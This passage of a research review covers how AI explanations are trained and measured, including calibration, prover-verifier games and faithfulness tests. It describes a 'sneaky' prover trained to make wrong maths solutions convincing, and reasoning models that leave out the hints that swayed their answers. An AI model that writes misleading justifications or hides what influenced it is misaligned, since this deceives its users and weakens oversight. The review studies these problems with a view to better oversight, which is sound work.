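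Readers may have done some partial checking. Someone who can't solve an integral might still notice a wrong sign in one line of the working, and a trace has many more lines to check than an answer. The two-sided explanations could also help by showing how weak the case against an answer is. In the published example, the answer was right, and the case against it listed mistakes someone could have made, such as treating an even function as odd, but none of them applied. A reader who noticed this could reasonably have become more confident in the answer. Fok and Weld's own variation on the maze supports the same idea. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to the recommended exit is little help, but routes to all three would let a person compare them.

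Other results suggest that people can use signs of a bad answer without checking the answer itself. A contradiction in an explanation shows that something is wrong with the explanation, though not necessarily with the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when sources were shown, even when nobody opened them. Well-calibrated confidence figures improved decisions in González and colleagues' study, although they give readers no way to check anything. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help by exposing an obvious error, but they think this is rare because systems often make mistakes for reasons that sound sensible.

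The evidence better supports a weaker version of the argument, that an explanation can help if it differs between right and wrong answers in a way readers notice. Giving readers something easy to check is the most dependable way to create that difference. Other signs, such as contradictions, are less dependable because they come from flaws in the model's writing. If the model's explanations were equally fluent and consistent for all its answers, contradictions would no longer reveal the wrong ones, even if it made just as many mistakes.

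#### When is it reasonable to rely on an answer?

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of overreliance, which counts every accepted wrong answer as a failure by the reader. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a reader is right 60% of the time, it is reasonable for the reader to accept the system's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether the reader had good grounds to expect the system to do better.

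By that standard, the buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment relied on the model too little, even though they followed most of its bad advice. Acceptance rates are still useful despite this objection, because over many answers they show whether an explanation helps people separate good answers from bad ones. But the objection means that a reader who can't check a system's answers or improve on them may do best to ignore the explanations and ask how often the system is right.

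## Can a model be trained directly on whether readers decide well?

A model can be trained this way, at least when another model plays the reader. Researchers have rewarded models for text that leads a simulated reader to the right decision, and later tests with people gave mostly encouraging results. But some of these models learned to show how sure they were rather than give better reasons.

The reward in these methods depends on what the reader concludes, not on whether the text matches a human critique or leads to a good revision. A model that knows whether an answer is right can therefore help its reader just by saying so, and this verdict leakage gets as much reward as a good explanation. LACIE and linguistic calibration, both from 2024, deliberately use this shortcut by training models to convey their confidence. Prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021 and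 OpenAI researchers adapted to written maths solutions in 2024, are designed to remove this shortcut so that the reader has to look at the reasons.

### Rewarding a listener's decisions

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to answer trivia questions so that a listener who doesn't know the answer can tell whether to accept it. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 questions, and a listener model estimated the probability that it would accept each one. The researchers blanked out the answers because the listener tended to rely on its own knowledge instead of on how the response sounded. They counted a response as accepted if this probability was above the median of 0.66, and they checked each answer against the known one, so each response was either correct or incorrect and either accepted or rejected.

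| Speaker's answer | Listener's decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Joint best |
| Wrong | Reject | Joint best |
| Right | Reject | Third |
| Wrong | Accept | Worst |

The researchers then paired responses to the same question and trained the speaker to make the higher-ranked one more probable and the other less probable. The ranking favours caution because it places accepting a wrong answer below rejecting a right one. It also gives no extra reward for knowing the answer, since a hesitant wrong answer ranks as high as a confident right one.

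After training, the speaker hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. One question asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film was helped by a Coolio song. The original model confidently named the wrong film, while the trained one guessed a Batman film, also wrong, but said it wasn't too sure. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model answered December, with the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and a stated confidence of 100%.

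Five crowdworkers then accepted or rejected the answers that the original and trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small model, gave to 100 questions. The researchers left out answers that the workers already knew. The published counts are enough to calculate discrimination.

| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
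| Discrimination, in points | 8 | 40 |

Discrimination improved by 32 points, about twice the improvement from links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The 95% interval is about 6 to 58 points if the judgements are treated as independent, but they probably weren't, because there were only five workers. Different workers also judged the two versions of the model.

Part of the improvement may also come from replies that contain no answer, which readers can reject without help. In an automatic test, the trained model declined to answer 25% of questions, compared with under 1% for the original. Still, both versions gave 37 right answers in the test with people, so the extra caution seems to have done little harm there.

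The listener's decisions mattered more than the correctness labels. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained a version of the speaker only to prefer right answers to wrong ones. The AUC of the simulated listener's probabilities was 0.54 for the original model, which is barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.58 after training on correctness alone and to 0.74 after LACIE.

However, LACIE does not teach a model to explain its answers, because the answer is blanked out and the listener cannot check whether the details support it. The researchers noticed that models without LACIE training sometimes invent memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema, and a detail like that can raise the listener's confidence as much as a real reason. LACIE does teach a model to convey how sure it is, and Steyvers and colleagues found that ordinary explanations do this poorly.

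### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Accepting or rejecting is a blunt measure, because it treats a reader who is 55% sure the same as one who is 95% sure. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead had the reader forecast the answer to a question after reading a paragraph on the topic. The reward is

$$R=\log f(y),$$

where $f(y)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer $y$. One paragraph was about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. It gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. A reader who adopts these figures gives the right answer a probability of 0.75, for a reward of −0.29. Complete certainty would have earned 0, the maximum.

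Claiming certainty every time does not maximise the average reward, though. Suppose there are two possible answers and the one the model picks is right 60% of the time. If the paragraph leads the reader to give that answer a 60% probability, the average reward is $0.6\log 0.6+0.4\log 0.4=-0.67$. If it leads the reader to give 90%, the average falls to $0.6\log 0.9+0.4\log 0.1=-0.98$. The reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

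In the first stage of training, Llama 2 7B, a small model, wrote several paragraphs on each topic. A stronger model merged them into one paragraph, which expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to imitate the merged paragraphs. In the second stage, Llama was trained by reinforcement learning with the forecast reward. Two small models stood in for the reader. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. Both had learned to do this from a larger model's forecasts.

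Band and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to make forecasts from the paragraphs and to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right.

| Training of the model | Readers' accuracy | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for containing the right answer | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitation of paragraphs with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 |
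| Imitation, then reward for forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The error of 0.404 is almost exactly what a reader would get by being certain every time and right 59.6% of the time. Readers had little reason to be less than certain, since those paragraphs rarely expressed doubt and they were told not to use their own knowledge. The fairer test of the forecast reward is the modest fall in error from 0.163 to 0.116, and the 95% intervals for those two figures overlap slightly.

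Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. A model that attached "60% sure" to every answer would have almost no calibration error if it were right 60% of the time, but readers would have no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that their model expressed a wide range of confidence, but they did not ask people to accept or reject answers.

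The method also worked less well on unfamiliar subjects. With a simulated reader, its calibration error was 0.108 on trivia and 0.342 on biomedical questions. This was still much lower than the 0.620 for the model rewarded for right answers, but stated confidence that is off by 34 points on average could easily mislead someone.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

A percentage gives the reader nothing to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained a model to write maths solutions whose mistakes a reader could find. A strong model, the prover, solved grade-school problems, and a much weaker one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was right.

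The prover had two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tried to write wrong ones that did. Since a sneaky solution can sound just as sure of itself as a helpful one, a confident tone tells the verifier nothing, and it has to examine the working. Training alternated between the two models:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers.
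2. The prover learned to do better in both roles against that verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the ones that had fooled the verifier, joined the training data for the next verifier.

The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score from the verifier is above the average for its group, written $v$ below.

| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
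| Right, above-average score | $+v$ | $-v$ |
| Wrong, above-average score | $-v$ | $+v$ |
| Any solution with a below-average score | −1 | −1 |

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contained the error that five times nine is 36, which is easy to spot. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, arriving at 75. A reader has to check the solution against the question to catch that mistake.

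Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness. It worked worse, probably because helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking for mistakes.

#### Could people check the solutions?

For the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half of the solutions they saw were right. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

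In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first tested a prover they had rewarded only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times over and became almost unreadable, although the final answers were still right. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. If errors had risen from 20% to 40%, for example, discrimination would have fallen from 60 points to 20.

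The game prevented this damage while the model got better at maths. People's accuracy and speed improved from round to round, and by the end they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as, but no better than, those the model wrote before any reinforcement learning.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, whose accuracy fell as the sneaky prover improved. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The researchers have not shown that the game makes people harder to fool, which would matter most if a model were trying to mislead them.

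The game produced solutions that people could check, but OpenAI reports that it improved accuracy only half as much as rewarding right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suspected that it was partly avoidable, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it.

### Separate models for solving and explaining

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original loss at about 20 points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%. They avoided this loss by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator must then rewrite the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, without changing the answer. As in OpenAI's game, the translator also has a sneaky role, in which it sees the right answer and must argue for a different one.

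| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Game similar to OpenAI's, one model | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The 22.3% figure probably makes OpenAI's game look worse than it is, because the model behind it couldn't work privately before writing its solution, whereas the solver and translator together could. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of the difference.

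Nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better organised, but a short, tidy argument for a wrong answer could be more misleading than a messy one. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to produce an argument for the solver's answer even then.

The reward does little to make such mistakes visible. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average with the verifier loses points equal to its standardised score, and one that scores below average always loses 2 points. The translator writes four versions at a time, so the highest possible standardised score is about 1.7. A defence of a wrong answer therefore always loses fewer points if the verifier scores it above average than if it scores it below.

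Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver. This is a much weaker standard than being a faithful explanation, since the translator can reach that answer through different reasoning. The translator's text is an explanation of correctness for another model's answer, like the critiques of the FeedbackQA reranker.

### Can weaker models follow stronger ones?

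Most reasoning models have had no training of this kind, and their working is often much harder to follow than a grade-school solution. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how much a weaker model gains from this working. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They cut off each trace at many points and had a small model continue each partial trace to an answer.

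Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points. If the small model is right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the traces, the transfer utility is 60%. If it is right 20% of the time at the first three points and 100% at the last, the transfer utility is only 40%, because the earlier steps did not help.

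GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were both 70% accurate, behind only the two GPT-OSS models, and they ranked first and third on transfer utility. The abstract therefore overstates the pattern when it says that the highest-performing models rank lowest. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a fairly weak correlation of −0.39.

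A trace could also score well by revealing the answer early, just as an explanation can reveal its verdict. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only the part of each trace before the right answer first appeared. The rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

They then had small models judge whether whole traces were right, which is closer to what a reader does. On maths, the small models raised fewer false alarms about traces from models with high transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of flagged traces that were wrong was about 0.9. On logic questions, this link held for errors the researchers had inserted. On science questions, it disappeared once they allowed for trace length. They suggest that a small model can recheck a calculation but can't confirm a scientific fact it doesn't know. The same should be true of people, according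 to Fok and Weld's argument.

#### Reward models barely notice

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether three ordinary reward models, including one that scores each step of a solution, give higher scores to working that is easier to follow. They used 1,761 problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the scores. For individual traces, the correlation between reward and transfer utility was practically zero (between −0.09 and +0.02). Training against these reward models would therefore give a model almost no incentive to write working that a weaker reader could use.

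It is less clear that people would want the traces with the highest transfer utility. Longer traces tended to score better, and those from Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 averaged roughly 3,000 words or more. Someone with 45 seconds to check an answer could read only a small part of a trace that long. The study did not include human readers.

### When a model stands in for the reader

None of these methods used people's decisions during training. The model learns to write for a simulated reader, so the text may suit that reader's habits and fail with others. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they changed the size of the verifier. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases about useful notations and concepts, and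 in one case gave a person's age as 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

Real and simulated readers also differed in the LACIE experiment. After training, the share of correct answers that the simulated listener accepted fell from 76% to 55%, while the share that people accepted fell only from 84% to 81%. The difference happened to favour the method, but it shows that results from a simulated reader can be quite inaccurate.

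Simulated and human readers matched much more closely for linguistic calibration, with errors of 0.108 for the simulated reader and 0.116 for people. This is probably because the model mostly stated percentages, which are hard to misread. Phrases such as "fairly sure" are more ambiguous, and Band and colleagues suggest that future models could adapt them to particular groups of users.

Text that helps one model often helps others. In the transfer experiments, the two small models' rankings had a correlation of 0.90, and the rankings from slightly stronger models mostly agreed with theirs. But language models learn from similar kinds of text, so they may share tendencies that people don't have.

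The simulated readers also use less background knowledge than many real readers would. The LACIE listener had instructions to ignore its own knowledge, and the tests of both LACIE and linguistic calibration excluded what people already knew. A doctor would combine a medical answer with their training, so a confident tone might have little effect, but a single checkable fact could decide whether they accept the answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also warn that people may be annoyed by their model's tendency to call questions obvious.

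Using real readers throughout training would take a lot of their time. LACIE used 100,000 responses, which would take one person 1,250 hours to judge at 45 seconds each. The text also keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so decisions about old text become less relevant. It would take less of people's time to collect some real decisions, train a simulated reader to predict them, and retest it on people as the text changes. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on people's judgements, but they rewarded approval whether or not the answer was right. A simulated reader trained on the same judgements could serve people better if training rewarded acceptance only when the answer was right.

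Training a model on whether readers decide well requires knowing which answers are right. Trivia and school maths come with answer keys, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't. Ratings like those in FeedbackQA could replace the key when careful raters can check the answer. Otherwise, the model would be rewarded when readers agree with the raters, even when the raters are wrong, and would learn to lead readers to the same mistakes.

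## How can the quality of an explanation be measured?

There is no single measure, because an explanation that scores very well for one purpose can score badly for another. Comparisons with human critiques and ratings by readers mostly measure whether an explanation resembles a good one. Tests of readers' decisions come closest to measuring usefulness. None of these methods shows whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Testing that requires experiments on the model itself. In such experiments, models' explanations of their own answers contained some information about how the models behave, but often left out what had influenced an answer.

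### One answer, two explanations

Suppose someone asks how long to isolate after a positive Covid-19 test, and a system returns the passage "Wash your hands for 20 seconds, and stay at home if you test positive." A person writes the critique "This answer does not include the isolation period." Two models also review the answer. One rates it "bad" and gives the true explanation "Those 20 seconds are only for hand-washing." The other rates it "excellent" and gives the false explanation "This answer does include the isolation period."

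Only the first row below is a real calculation. The rest are illustrative figures, which assume that four of ten readers would reject the answer if they saw no explanation.

| Measure | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the human critique | 0 | 0.93 |
| Average rating from people, of 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Human reasons recovered | 50% | 0% |
| Successful revisions, of 5 | 0 | 0 |
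| Readers who reject the answer, of 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Readers who can predict the model's rating, of 10 | 9 | 10 |

A simple measure of word overlap divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts. All seven words of the false explanation also occur in the eight-word critique, which adds only the word "not", so the explanation scores $2\times 7/(7+8)=0.93$. BLEU, the most common measure in early research on explanations, also compares short phrases, but a text with the opposite meaning can still score well. Hase and colleagues point out another problem with using BLEU to judge a model's explanations of its own answers. If the model picks a wrong label, an explanation for the right label will look more like the human one, even though it contradicts the model's answer.

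Human raters can consider what an explanation means, but they may prefer a complete, confident sentence to a curt remark about hand-washing. They also seem to like explanations that give away the answer. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings on a five-point scale and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether a model could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that allowed this were rated 0.2 to 0.3 points higher. Training on such ratings would therefore encourage verdict leakage. Wang and colleagues tested ratings from a language model for RM-NLHF and found them no safer.

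Measuring the share of human reasons that an explanation recovers comes closer to judging its meaning. A strict scorer might give the true explanation half a point, because it implies that the isolation period is missing without stating it. But a valid objection that no human critic made gets no credit. False claims can also leave the score unchanged. Under Wang and colleagues' rationale consistency measure, a model that found all four human reasons and invented a fifth would still score 100%.

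Both explanations fail the revision test if the model revising the answer doesn't know the isolation period. A critique that gave only the right number would pass, as in the example about the price of pens.

The true explanation scores best on readers' decisions because it leads nine of ten readers to reject the answer. The single word "bad" might have worked just as well, both here and in the FeedbackQA test by Li and colleagues. A model that objects to every answer might also have scored as well, and only a test that includes right answers too would detect this.

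### Can a reader predict the model's output?

The last row of the table shows simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output from its explanation. The false explanation gets the top score because it makes the model's rating of "excellent" obvious, and simulatability does not depend on whether that rating is right.

Some outputs are easy to predict without help, so researchers subtract the observer's accuracy without the explanation. For input $x$, explanation $e$ and model output $\hat{y}$, the gain is

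$$\text{Acc}(\hat{y}\mid x,e)-\text{Acc}(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

If four of ten readers would have guessed "bad" and six "excellent" without an explanation, the true explanation improves prediction by 50 percentage points and the false one by 40.

An explanation can produce this gain just by stating the output. Hase and colleagues therefore introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They train a model to act as the observer, and count an explanation as leaking if the model can predict the output from the explanation alone. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two with equal weight. The following example uses an invented set of 100 explanations.

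| Observer's correct predictions | Leaking (80) | Non-leaking (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the input only | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
| With the explanation | 80 (100%) | 9 (45%) | 89 |
| Gain, in points | +25 | −15 | +17 |

The ordinary gain is 17 points, but

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}(25-15)=5.$$

Unlike the overall figure, the adjustment shows that explanations made prediction worse whenever they didn't give away the answer.

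LAS reduces the advantage of leaking but doesn't remove it. In the example, the observer could have earned the whole 25-point gain by copying. The 20 non-leaking explanations together also count as much as the other 80, so a few odd cases among the 20 can change the score considerably.

The measure still showed large differences that BLEU missed. Hase and colleagues tested two models on the sentence pairs from e-SNLI. One wrote explanations without reference to the label it had chosen, and the other wrote explanations to justify the label it had chosen. Their BLEU scores were almost identical, at 19.5 and 19.4, but their LAS scores were −15.8 and 4.3. Human explanations also had a LAS score of 4.3. The higher-scoring model justified its label after choosing it, so a good LAS score does not prove that an explanation describes how the model made its choice.

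The researchers also did the observer's task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage matched the model's fairly well (rank correlation 0.53), but their estimates of how much each explanation helped matched less well (0.29). The automatic score is therefore a rough substitute for a test with people.

In a further experiment, they rewarded a model when the observer could predict its output from the input and explanation together, and penalised it when the explanation alone was enough. In one version, the share of explanations that leaked the answer fell from 86% to 75%. Only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, so the penalty reduced leakage without clearly making the explanations more informative.

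### Predicting answers to related questions

Copying becomes much less useful if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this test counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", an observer will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins as well. If the model correctly answers "no", its explanation has still misled the observer about the model.

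Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related yes-or-no questions for each explanation. People then worked out what the explanation implied about each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing. Precision is the share of the remaining questions, $C^*$, on which the reader's prediction $h(x')$ matches the model's actual answer $o(x')$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=o(x')].$$

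If readers can make a prediction for six of the ten questions and four of those predictions are right, precision is 67%. An explanation could have high precision by covering only near copies of the original question, so the researchers also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation covers.

Neither measure requires the explanation to be true. A model that explained its answers by saying that all birds can fly, and answered "yes" when asked whether penguins and ostriches can fly, would have perfect precision.

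GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on factual questions, and GPT-3.5's had about 77%. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. The study had no group that made predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the roughly 80% precision was due to the explanations. The explanations clearly had some effect, because precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the models justify an answer they had not chosen.

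Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, but the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), so the explanations people rated higher were no more likely to help them predict the model.

### Why human critiques teach plausibility

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, those ratings measure plausibility, and predictions of the model's behaviour are one way to test faithfulness. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinion of the explanation or their idea of the right answer. A faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistaken reasoning, but people naturally prefer an account of what the model should have done.

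Training on human critiques has the same bias. Suppose two models both rate the hand-washing passage "bad" and explain that the 20 seconds are only for hand-washing. One compared the passage with the question, while the other rates every answer under 20 words "bad". They get the same reward, whether it comes from matching a human critique, the human label or both, because the reward depends on the explanation and the verdict, not on how the model reached them.

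On other questions, the length rule would lead to wrong verdicts, so training might eventually remove it. That would make the model a better reviewer, but it would not train the model to mention the rule in its explanations while it was still using it.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation makes a prediction convincing whether or not the prediction is right.

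Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness improve together in more capable models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer to it. The success rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in model size, and larger models' edits also agreed more with the reasons people gave. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and a measure of faithfulness based on changing a model's internal activity, though the sample was small.

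These results can be consistent with Chen and colleagues' near-zero correlation, which came from comparing several explanations of the same question. A more capable model may give explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, even if the more convincing of two explanations is no more likely to be the faithful one. Neither result shows that training on human critiques would make a given model more faithful.

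### Do models mention what influenced them?

One way to test an explanation's faithfulness is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often left the hint out of their reasoning, and mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time, according to Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

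Young gave 12 openly available models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, and collected 10,506 answers that matched the hint instead of the right answer. Young then used a keyword search to find references to the hint in each model's reasoning and in the answer that a user would see.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
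| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answer did not mention the hint in about two thirds of cases. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned it ranged from 20% for the most open model to 95% for the least open. This share was 39% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 72% when it was an earlier answer that the model might repeat to stay consistent. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) also found large differences between types of hint. Models acknowledged more than 80% of correct hints given as equations, but often used simpler ones without mentioning them.

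Young's figures are approximate. A keyword search can't distinguish "I followed the professor" from "the professor is wrong", and it misses paraphrases. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, although the models would sometimes have made the same mistake without a hint. Hint tests cover only one influence at a time, so a model could pass by learning to mention hints and still give a false account of everything else.

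### Do explanations help others predict the model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is more encouraging. Its researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five models, including some of the 18, then predicted each model's answer about a second patient, whose profile differed in at most two respects. They did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

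$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error and scores 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to 4 to 11 more correct predictions per 100. On average, the explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide. They were much less informative about moral dilemmas (6%) than about diabetes (43%).

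Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who trusted that principle would have predicted that it would continue.

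The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT, that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, out of roughly 30 to 36. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another capable model could also give. The rest may reflect knowledge that only the explaining model had.

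Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on 50 yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their predictions improved, although some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. When language models made the predictions, the explanations improved a weaker model's score by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model could already predict more of the answers without explanations.

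### Training a model to report on itself

A model can also learn about itself from experiments instead of human critiques. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed something in a model or its input, recorded what happened to the output, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result. This training rewards faithfulness directly, because the right explanation depends on what the model does.

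One task was to predict whether removing a hint would change the model's answer, and to what. In another, while the model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a similar sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the model would still answer "France". The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right for one small model, Qwen3-8B.

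| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a very large difference, and the copy of Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour better than a different model with the same training did. This suggests privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that outsiders lack. But in a third task, describing what an internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B responds to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100). The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals.

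The explanations in these tasks were short statements in a fixed format. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that arises in ordinary conversations. Its automated investigator finds a strange response, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma misdescribed what a short piece of code does. When the investigator renamed two misleading variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

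The researchers trained models on thousands of such experiments to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, even on hint tests they had not been trained on. But a different model trained on the same data made these predictions equally well, so there was no sign of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another negative result, in which models were no better at estimating the randomness setting used for their own output than the one used for other models' output.

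Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models had learned from the automated investigator's explanations, which Karvonen and colleagues regard as convincing but often partly incorrect. Imitating such explanations can teach a model to sound convincing without being correct, even when the explanations are about the model itself.

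Good results on hint tests may also fail to carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved scores by 35 points on hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanations. Someone who wants to know how a model behaves has little reason to care whether an accurate report comes from privileged access or from training on past experiments, unless no experiment can check the report.

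### When does an unfaithful explanation matter?

The model that rates every answer under 20 words "bad" rejects the hand-washing passage, and its explanation is that the 20 seconds are only for hand-washing. This explanation is unfaithful, but a reader can check it against the passage, see that it is true and reject the answer. Knowing about the length rule would not change that decision, but it would matter to a developer, or to a reader deciding whether to trust the model's next verdict.

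Unfaithfulness matters for a single answer when the reader can't check the reasons and treats the model as an independent source. Imagine someone who asks a yes-or-no question and mentions that a friend thinks the answer is yes. The friend is right 60% of the time on such questions and the model 80%. If the model also answers "yes" and has judged independently, the probability that they are both right is

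$$\frac{0.6\times 0.8}{0.6\times 0.8+0.4\times 0.2}=86\%.$$

If the model only repeated the friend's opinion, its agreement adds no evidence and the probability is still 60%. A fluent justification that leaves out the friend's influence would lead the reader to count one opinion twice. This risk is realistic. When the visible answers of Young's models matched a professor's opinion, about 41% of them didn't mention that opinion.

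A faithful explanation is also important when the decision affects someone else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites the defendant's previous convictions, but the prediction depended on the defendant's neighbourhood. The judge may be able to confirm the convictions, but that doesn't justify the prediction, and the defendant loses the chance to challenge the actual reason.

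In such cases, the most useful explanation may be one that people would rate poorly. "I rated this answer bad because it is short" is a weak argument and would match no sensible human critique, but it would show a reader who couldn't see the passage that the verdict deserved little trust. The remark about hand-washing would make the same verdict look well founded.
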